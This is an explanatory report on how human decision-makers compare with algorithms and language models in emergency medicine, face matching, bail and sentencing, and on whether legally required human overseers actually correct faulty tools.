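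The press release claimed that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, called this too optimistic, because the model's task was to offer a second opinion and nobody used that opinion to treat a patient. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that LLMs are good at interpreting information a physician has gathered but "not at all good" at much of the gathering, such as examining the patient and phoning other people. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* reports that he also doubted the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a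 month in hospital.

Newer models may well do better than o1, which Thomas Buckley, a co-author of the study, called "kind of like ancient history", according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. But epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a study in which 21 LLMs, newer models among them, did fairly well at naming the final diagnosis but consistently badly at listing the possibilities beforehand, the task at which o1 beat the physicians. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so a hospital could not settle the matter by picking the result it preferred.

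Only a prospective trial, which follows patients from the moment the tool is in use, can show whether better lists lead to better care. The Boston researchers were planning such trials in 2026. In the closest large study to this, Korom and colleagues worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test a model that checked clinicians' notes across almost 40,000 visits to ordinary clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, but their patients did not report clearly better recoveries. The clinicians also made the final decisions, so the study tested the model as an adviser and not as a replacement for them.

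### Chatbots that tell emergencies to wait

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, judges the urgency of a case. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6 per cent), the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone straight to hospital.

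The 64 responses come from only four cases, which cover just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In one version, the chatbot noted rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, and then reassured him that he was "still speaking in full sentences". The chatbot made no such mistakes in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. This pattern is worrying for people whose illness starts quietly, like Dana's mother.

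In borderline cases, the recommended urgency also shifted more often when family or friends had made light of the symptoms (13.3 per cent of responses) than when they had not (3.3 per cent). Ramaswamy and colleagues stress the shifts towards less urgent care, but these were only 21 of the 40 shifts.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the original test was partly to blame. It made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave one version of each of the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17 per cent of responses. When they answered in their own words, the rate rose to 50 per cent, but all the responses counted as failures advised the patient to see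 a doctor the same day, which scorers rated one step short of going to hospital. Writing freely had the opposite effect in a separate experiment with another asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

For a patient typing at home, the free answer seems the fairer test, since advice to be seen today, with a list of warning signs, may well get him to hospital in time. The forced choice of a letter is more realistic for a fully automatic triage desk, which has to put every patient in a category to decide who goes next. Software at such a desk could still ask questions first, but neither study allowed for that.

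Other tests of AI triage give lower figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 per cent, and no study attributed serious harm to the software. The lowest rate may be partly due to a strict definition that counted only mistakes that could cause harm. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the rates were 10.0 per cent for ChatGPT, 15.6 per cent for Gemini and 22.2 per cent for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

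These numbers don't show that people would fail less often than the machines. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whom ChatGPT Health told to wait. They may be right, but they did not test this by giving the cases to nurses.

### The same symptoms in a different patient

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues (2025) of whether a patient's social description changes an LLM's advice when it should not. They wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, with identical clinical facts. Nine LLMs produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times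 as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

Some of these differences could help patients by getting them seen sooner. But invasive procedures carry risks, and a homeless man with chest pain gains little from a psychiatric assessment. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a far weaker form of the same tendency in ten LLMs. The odds of a mental health recommendation were 49 per cent higher for patients with low incomes and 63 per cent higher for homeless Black patients.

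ChatGPT Health showed no significant effect of race, but the test was too small to rule one out. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Omar and colleagues' test can be run on software any number of times, but it would hardly work on a doctor, who would notice that she was reading the same case for the thirty-second time. A hospital can therefore find this kind of bias in a model before using it, whereas finding out how New York's judges treated Black defendants required years of records and a lot of statistical analysis.

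### Matching faces

Nobody has compared officers with software on whether to stop or shoot someone, but researchers have compared people with software on one police task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave both the same 20 difficult pairs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person is rated higher than a pair showing different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1. The typical student scored 0.68 and the typical forensic face examiner 0.93. An algorithm from 2015 did no better than the students, but the best one from 2017 scored 0.96.

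Detectives usually have one poor image to compare with a database of millions. The software returns the most similar faces it can find, whether or not the right person is among them, and somebody then has to choose between lookalikes. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like these from a passport system. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A police force that relies on an ordinary officer to catch the software's mistakes may therefore miss many of them.

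In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video, and she picked Williams. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the software picks people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who sees one of them in a line-up is quite likely to pick that person too.

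By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Basic detective work, such as checking an alibi, would have cleared most of them. There are surely others, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran. Human eyewitnesses also make mistakes, which contributed to well over half of the American convictions that the Innocence Project, a legal charity, lists as overturned by DNA evidence.

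The software also makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. In 2019, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or East Asian people as two white people, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police use to search their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white faces, 4.0 per cent of Asian faces and 5.5 per cent of Black faces. The Guardian reported that police leaders had earlier chosen a stricter setting that reduced the bias, but dropped it after forces complained of getting fewer leads.

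### When every site makes the same mistake

A machine and a group of people can have the same error rate and still pose very different risks. Suppose that 80 per cent of searches involve white faces, 10 per cent Asian and 10 per cent Black. The British software's overall rate of false matches would then be:

(0.8 × 0.04%) + (0.1 × 4.0%) + (0.1 × 5.5%) ≈ 1%

Detectives who wrongly matched 1 per cent of people from every group would have the same average error rate as the software, but a Black man's risk of being wrongly matched would be more than five times as high with the software. Moving to another city would not lower that risk, because every force searches the same database with the same software.

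Repeated errors matter in hospitals too. Suppose nurses under-triage 10 per cent of emergency patients and their mistakes are independent, while software under-triages the same 10 per cent every time. If 1,000 emergency patients each visit two hospitals, the nurses will under-triage about ten of them twice (10 per cent of 10 per cent). If both hospitals use the software, 100 patients will be under-triaged twice, because the second assessment repeats the first one's mistakes.

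Buying from several companies may not solve this. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test with the original format, all eight emergency mistakes were on one case, the asthma attack described without test results. The six models each answered it twice, and eight of their 12 answers were wrong. They made no mistakes in 36 answers on the other three emergencies. The biases that Omar and colleagues found also appeared in all nine LLMs they tested.

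Kleinberg and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan later studied this problem in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). They compare it to planting one crop everywhere, which lets one disease destroy every field. They show that when several employers use the same hiring algorithm, their choices can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any method each would have used alone.

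But human mistakes are not independent either. Doctors tend to look for heart attacks in people with chest pain, so Dana's mother might meet the same wrong assumption at three hospitals in a row, and 87 per cent of New York's bail judges had a racial bias in the same direction. A shared mistake in software is easier to correct, because one update can reach every site overnight, while retraining thousands of doctors takes years. But the same update could also spread a new mistake just as fast.

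Using a model to decide bail could make mistakes harder to notice, and so harder to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their model because New York's lenient judges released the kind of people whom strict judges jailed. If one model made every decision, courts would jail everyone whom it wrongly rated as dangerous and never find out that they were harmless. A court could preserve some evidence by releasing a few randomly chosen defendants whom the model rated as dangerous, but it would have to explain the policy to anyone they went on to hurt.

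## When a human overrules the machine, who is usually right?

A person who can overrule a machine may catch mistakes that it would otherwise repeat at every site, but may also replace its right answers with wrong ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the problem in his essay *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). A formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to see a film that night, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the people in its data had none.

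### Too many broken legs

Meehl did not conclude that people should overrule formulas freely. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule one, because it is unmistakable and almost settles the question. The grey face of Dana's mother is a weaker reason, because poor light may make her look grey and some grey-faced patients have nothing urgent wrong with them. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with formulas and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

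Even someone who is good at spotting exceptions can be wrong in most of her overrides, because exceptions are rare. Suppose a formula sorts 2,000 patients and gets 25 of them wrong because it lacks a relevant fact. A nurse notices that fact in 20 of the 25. She also mistakenly thinks she sees such a fact in 80 of the other 1,975 patients, a false alarm rate of only about 4 per cent. She overrides the formula 100 times, and 80 of those overrides are mistakes.

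### When is the power to override worth keeping?

Being wrong four times out of five sounds like a good reason to take the power away, but that depends on how much harm each kind of override does. Suppose a share p of overrides is right and each of these prevents harm H, while the rest are wrong and each causes harm C. Overriding helps on balance when the harm prevented is greater than the harm caused:

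p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the share of overrides that has to be right:

p > C / (C + H)

If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, more than half of the overrides must be right for overriding to reduce harm overall. The nurse's 100 overrides would then prevent 20 units of harm and cause 80, so the patients would be better off if she had followed the formula.

But suppose all her overrides send patients for an urgent test, and a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless test. The share that must be right for the overrides to break even falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Hers is 20 per cent, so her overrides prevent 200 units of harm and cause 80.

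A nurse would need to be far more reliable to cancel tests that the formula recommends than to order extra ones. Cancelling correctly would save a needless test, but cancelling wrongly would miss an emergency. If a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless test, more than 10/11 of her cancellations (about 91 per cent) would have to be right for them to do more good than harm. A hospital could therefore let nurses raise a patient's urgency on their own but require a second opinion before they lower it. It would have to count longer waits for other patients as part of the harm of raising urgency unnecessarily, because if nurses marked half the patients as urgent, the label would no longer show who needs care first.

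To apply the test, a hospital or court also needs to know how often overrides are right. That is hard to find out in bail cases because of selective labels, meaning that a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether people are usually right when they overrule a machine. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A risk assessment tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing court and one for the chance of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges could overrule the tool for any reason. They jailed 12 per cent of the defendants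 it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing.

A judge might overrule the tool for either of two reasons. She may agree with its ranking of defendants by risk but want to release more or fewer of them, or she may think it has ranked particular defendants wrongly. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill at predicting behaviour, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 with the lowest risk scores.

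Some of those 85 had been in jail. As in the New York bail study, the researchers extended the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate how often defendants below a given score would get into trouble if all of them were released. The estimate was 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the tool recommended releasing.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. On average, the defendants whom judges released missed court or faced a new arrest 2.4 percentage points more often than those whom the tool would have released. The researchers estimated that automating the decisions, while jailing the same number of people, would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also found that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release.

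The last figure is much less certain than the first. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all of them. The 90 per cent figure has a standard error of only 6 points, and it held up when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so it is unlikely that the judges looked bad merely because they cared more about serious crime. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, which suggests that the differences between them were not just luck.

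The study also reports that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate would be 14.7 per cent, lower than the 15.9 per cent under its judges. But these are rates among released defendants, and the judges released only 83 per cent. Releasing everyone would raise the number who commit misconduct from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 defendants. The difference between the two rates is also small enough to be due to chance.

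### Lenient and harsh overrides

A judge can improve on the tool's recommendations even if the tool would choose better than she does when releasing the same share of defendants. If she releases a harmless man whom the tool recommended jailing, he is better off, even if releasing someone else would have been better still.

The study's figures allow a rough version of the earlier test. About 29 per cent of defendants whom judges released against the tool's recommendation got into trouble, 14.8 percentage points more than among those released in line with it. So about 71 of every 100 lenient overrides kept someone out of jail who then stayed out of trouble. These overrides did more good than harm unless a released defendant getting into trouble is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless jailing (71 / 29).

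The harsh overrides are harder to defend. If the people judges jailed against the tool's recommendation were like others with low scores, only about 14 in 100 would have committed misconduct if released. Jailing them would do more good than harm only if misconduct were more than six times as bad as a needless jailing (86 / 14).

Someone who thinks misconduct is twice as bad as a needless jailing should favour the lenient overrides and oppose the harsh ones, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should do the reverse. Favouring both is consistent only if the judges could tell which low-scoring defendants were dangerous, and the comparison at equal release rates suggests that most judges could not.

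### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to see how the better ones differed. They put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that she had done worse than the tool, so the better group probably includes a few who also did slightly worse. As a group, the better judges still beat the tool by 1.5 percentage points, while the weaker ones did worse than it by 3.5.

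The two groups overrode the tool about equally often. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant link among the several traits tested, so it may be a coincidence.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, so both groups used those inputs in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the other information they considered improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

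The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whose file noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict trouble. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After they heard about someone else who had been free before trial and now faced a charge such as murder or rape, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no such reaction. Across all judges, the drop was 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants.

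In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the less accurate judges gave more weight to race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford to pay. Most judges produced wider racial gaps than the tool among equally risky defendants, but judges who were more accurate than the tool tended to produce narrower gaps than it did.

The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they set, and not only because they predicted better. They set money bail less often, and more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or deal with a drug or alcohol problem. If supervision or treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, a machine that only chooses between jail and release would lose that benefit.

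To keep only the good overrides, a court would have to identify the judges who make them, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to grade most of them reliably. Teaching the weaker judges what the better ones look for might be more practical, though nobody has shown that it works.

### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results for the machine. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history to score his risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff gave the judge the scores only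 for even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews studies of risk assessment in criminal courts and similarly finds that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

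The county decided to score all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020 without waiting for the results of the randomized study, as its policy manager announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

Most of the same researchers, led by Ben-Michael, then asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It never did, so they studied the cases where it and the judge disagreed. In the 943 cases without scores, the judge released 195 defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 whom it recommended releasing. The researchers knew from the records how the 195 behaved. For the 89, they calculated the best and worst that could have happened, using the other half of the trial to narrow the range. The range was narrow enough to be useful because in most of the disagreements the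 judge had released the defendant.

Ben-Michael and his colleagues found that the tool would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. It would not have been significantly better or worse at avoiding the opposite mistake, releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. Their finding that replacing the judge would make decisions worse therefore rests mainly on needless bail, and how much worse depends on how bad needless bail is. The judge was clearly better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that figure, the result was inconclusive. For violent crime, according to a longer version of the paper, the judge was clearly better even if a needless bail is only 0.35 times as bad. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 1:100 to 100:1.

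The judge followed the tool's recommendation in about 76 per cent of cases when shown the scores and 70 per cent without them, but made mistakes at the same rate. The researchers calculated that the judge should see the scores only for defendants with many risk factors, and that even this would prevent only one mistake in every hundred cases.

The LLM test put the machine at an unnecessary disadvantage. Llama 3, a model Meta released in 2024, received only the facts that went into the tool, while the judge could also read the police account. Llama 3 chose cash bail when it wasn't needed more often than the judge did. A newer model with the whole file might do better, but this trial didn't test one.

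### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that the studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to release as many people as the judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unadjusted, including how many people should face cash bail. In the cases decided without scores, the tool recommended cash bail for 37 per cent of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25 per cent.

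A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The table shows an invented group of 100 defendants, 25 of whom would commit a crime if released without bail.

| | Cash bail | Needless bail | Released and commits a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Tool, as it stands | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 |

At its current cut-off, the tool makes 32 mistakes, as many as the judge, but more of them are needless bail. Anyone who thinks needless bail is the worse mistake will prefer the judge. But if the court uses the tool's ranking and sets bail for only the 25 riskiest people, the tool makes 28 mistakes, with fewer of each kind than the judge. Both studies could therefore be right about the same tool, and a court that found its tool too harsh could change the cut-off without giving the decision back to the judge. The Dane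 County results do not show whether changing the cut-off would be enough there.

The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the public defender said little. The judge in Dane County had the police account and sometimes information from lawyers on both sides, so he or she had more chance of learning an unusual, important fact that the algorithm didn't take into account.

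The tools also differed. The city had developed its own and updated it several times using data on local defendants, which may explain why a far more sophisticated model reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

Each study also has a weakness that the other avoids. Angelova and colleagues had to assume that the trend among lenient judges continues. The trial's results cover only 1,891 cases from unfinished data and do not distinguish between the county's judges. If Dane County had a judge as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city, the trial's results would still look much the same.

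### Sparing the young in Virginia

Both studies assume everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. That is reasonable for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. It is less reasonable for sentencing, where a judge may also consider how much the offender is to blame.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2022) examines what happened when Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing. The state wanted to keep people convicted of crimes such as theft and drug offences out of prison if they were among the least dangerous. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and over time the judges seemed to use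 the scores less.

Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised the score considerably. But judges kept treating young defendants more leniently than their scores suggested.

Suppose a 19-year-old with a 40 per cent chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old with a 20 per cent chance commit the same theft. A judge who has one prison place and cares only about preventing crime should give it to the 19-year-old. A judge who thinks teenagers are less to blame may send the older man to prison instead. A researcher who counts only new offences will record this as an error, even if the second judge predicted both risks perfectly. The share of right overrides in the earlier test has no single value here, because the two judges disagree about which overrides are right.

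Stevenson and Doleac suggest that conflicts like this may have led earlier studies to exaggerate how badly judges predict. That explanation does not apply to the bail judges who jailed people for having no telephone number, because the law gave them no other goal.

Judges' leniency toward young offenders is a weak argument for leaving each decision to a judge, because youth is a familiar reason for leniency that lawmakers could write into the tool, for example by leaving out the points for age. The tool would then predict reoffending less well, but its recommendations would be closer to what judges, and perhaps the public, want from a sentence.

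### Overrides that nobody records

People can also change a tool's answer before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia. Officers there question defendants in jail and calculate a score for the bail hearing. An officer who disagrees with the tool's recommendation may formally override it by giving the court written reasons. But many interviewees said they also shaped the result in ways that left no trace.

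Some of this depends on how an officer fills in the form. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the tax authorities knew about the job, because the question was really about how the person spends his time. A stricter colleague might count the same person as unemployed. Jail staff can have an even larger effect. Officers in one area suspected them of falsely reporting that defendants had refused an interview, to avoid arranging one. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate.

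Removing the judge would leave these hidden overrides in place. They also make comparisons between judges and tools less clear-cut, because a score can reflect an officer's sympathy or a guard's laziness. Some of them may well be improvements. Riley cites research on child protection in which caseworkers made decisions more accurate by overriding a tool, and other research in which their overrides narrowed racial gaps. But nobody can find out whether an override was right unless it is recorded.

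### Cardiac arrests on the telephone

Doctors also override guidelines, and the results can resemble those for bail. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Most of the doctors' departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification, and many doctors did no better than chance.

The best trial in emergency care involved dispatchers, the people who answer emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what a frightened caller says, then send help and explain how to give chest compressions. The trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021), tested software that listened to calls in Copenhagen. Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049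 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls.

On its own, the software identified 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers without alerts. But it wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of other calls, compared with 0.4 per cent for the dispatchers.

The alerts made little difference. Dispatchers who saw them recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent), and those who did not recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers usually recognised the flagged arrests without an alert, which left little room for improvement. But those who saw the alerts still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged.

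The software's many false alarms are a reason to leave the decision with dispatchers. Of the 2,581 cardiac arrest alerts that dispatchers saw, 2,263, or about seven in eight, were false. If dispatchers correctly ignored all of these and wrongly ignored 22 real arrests, they were right 99 per cent of the time when they disagreed with the software.

Even so, the dispatchers do not clearly pass the test. Letting them ignore alerts does more good than harm only if missing an arrest is less than about 103 times as bad as responding to a false alarm (2,263 / 22). A false alarm ties up an ambulance crew and may lead a caller to press hard on the chest of someone whose heart is beating. A patient whose arrest is missed can die as a result, although many of these patients would have died anyway, and an ambulance may be on its way for another reason. Dispatchers presumably also acted on some of the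 false alarms, which would lower the figure of 103. So the nurse should keep her power to order tests, even though she was wrong in 80 of her 100 overrides, but it is unclear whether dispatchers who were right 99 per cent of the time should be free to ignore an alert.

An emergency service can require a quick check before a dispatcher ignores an alert, rather than always trusting either the dispatcher or the software. The dispatcher could ask the caller once more whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and might catch some of the 22 without sending crews to 2,263 false alarms.

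## Does a required human overseer still protect people?

An emergency service can choose how much say to give its dispatchers, but in much of the world the law requires a person to take part in the decision. This protects people only if the overseer would stop a bad decision. The most direct evidence on whether overseers do so comes from a detention tool that the American government altered in 2017.

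### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in some similarly serious way. The organisation that makes the decision must comply. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

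Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a hospital that has a nurse click "approve" could argue that it does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts its main duty on the company that builds a high-risk system. High-risk uses include emergency triage, some police risk assessments and software that helps judges apply the law. The builder must make it possible for an overseer to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under another article, the hospital or court that uses the system must choose overseers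 with the training and authority to do this.

For face matching, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this for the police. Passport officers did badly at matching faces, so a second person may not help much, because the same lookalike could fool both.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Court rules proposed in India in 2026 would bar AI from assessing risk in bail cases, even if a human signs the decision.

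### Ben Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict only "solely" automated decisions, the least demanding approach he found. Others are stricter. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

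Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these rules ask of them, and that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that they can. He thinks the rules also do harm, because a faulty tool becomes acceptable once a person oversees it, and the vendor and the agency can then shift responsibility for its mistakes onto that person.

A Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS risk scores when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Loomis objected that he could not check the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's supreme court noted that outside studies had tested the scores' accuracy. It upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the scores had not determined it and judges were free to disagree with them. But that freedom is of little use if a judge cannot tell when a score is wrong.

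Green would neither ban algorithms nor let them run alone. He would make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and would require public review and approval of that justification.

The best reply to Green is that an overseer and a public review catch different mistakes. A reviewer with a year of records can tell that the software misses too many heart attacks in women, which a triage nurse cannot learn from one shift. But only the nurse will see the grey face of Dana's mother. Green's argument is an objection to using the nurse as a substitute for testing. The AI Act does not do this, since it also requires builders to test accuracy and check their data.

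His claim that people cannot perform the task is also too broad. The judge in Dane County set needless cash bail less often than the tool would have, and Copenhagen's dispatchers were right in the great majority of their disagreements with the software. But this reply depends on overseers acting when they see a good reason to object.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. Since 2013 its officers have entered each person's record and interview answers into a risk assessment tool. The tool rates the person's risk of absconding and danger to the public as low, medium or high and recommends what to do. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision, so every case has two human overseers.

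Until 5 June 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said the change aligned the tool with a presidential order to end "catch and release".

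In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) tested whether officers judged each case on its merits by looking for a sudden break in their decisions on the date the risk assessment software changed. The people in custody were no different after the change, so officers judging on the merits would have started rejecting the tool's advice much more often. Instead, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. When an officer did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule it.

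The suddenness of the drop is good evidence that the software contributed, since a general hardening of attitudes would have been more gradual. But ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the two changes. If managers also gave staff new instructions that week, the effect would look the same.

Automation bias alone does not explain the result. Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Officers who simply trusted the tool would have followed both kinds of recommendation.

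Records from ICE's New York office help clarify the officers' role. Hausman (2020) analysed them in *Declaration of David Hausman* for lawyers suing the agency. The table shows people whom the tool rated as having a low risk of absconding and of endangering the public.

| Year | Tool: release | Tool: ask supervisor | Tool: detain | Released or offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
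| 2014 | 234 | 1 | 96 | 215 | 116 (35%) |
| 2016 | 82 | 0 | 31 | 47 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 148 | 72 | 24 | 36 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 0 | 144 | 19 | 5 | 158 (97%) |

In 2017 the tool recommended releasing 148 of these people before it was changed so that it could no longer recommend release. ICE released or offered bond to only 36 people that year, so officers and supervisors must have rejected at least 112 of the 148 recommendations. In 2018 the tool left the decision on 144 low-risk people to a supervisor. Even if all five people released that year came from this group, supervisors detained the other 139.

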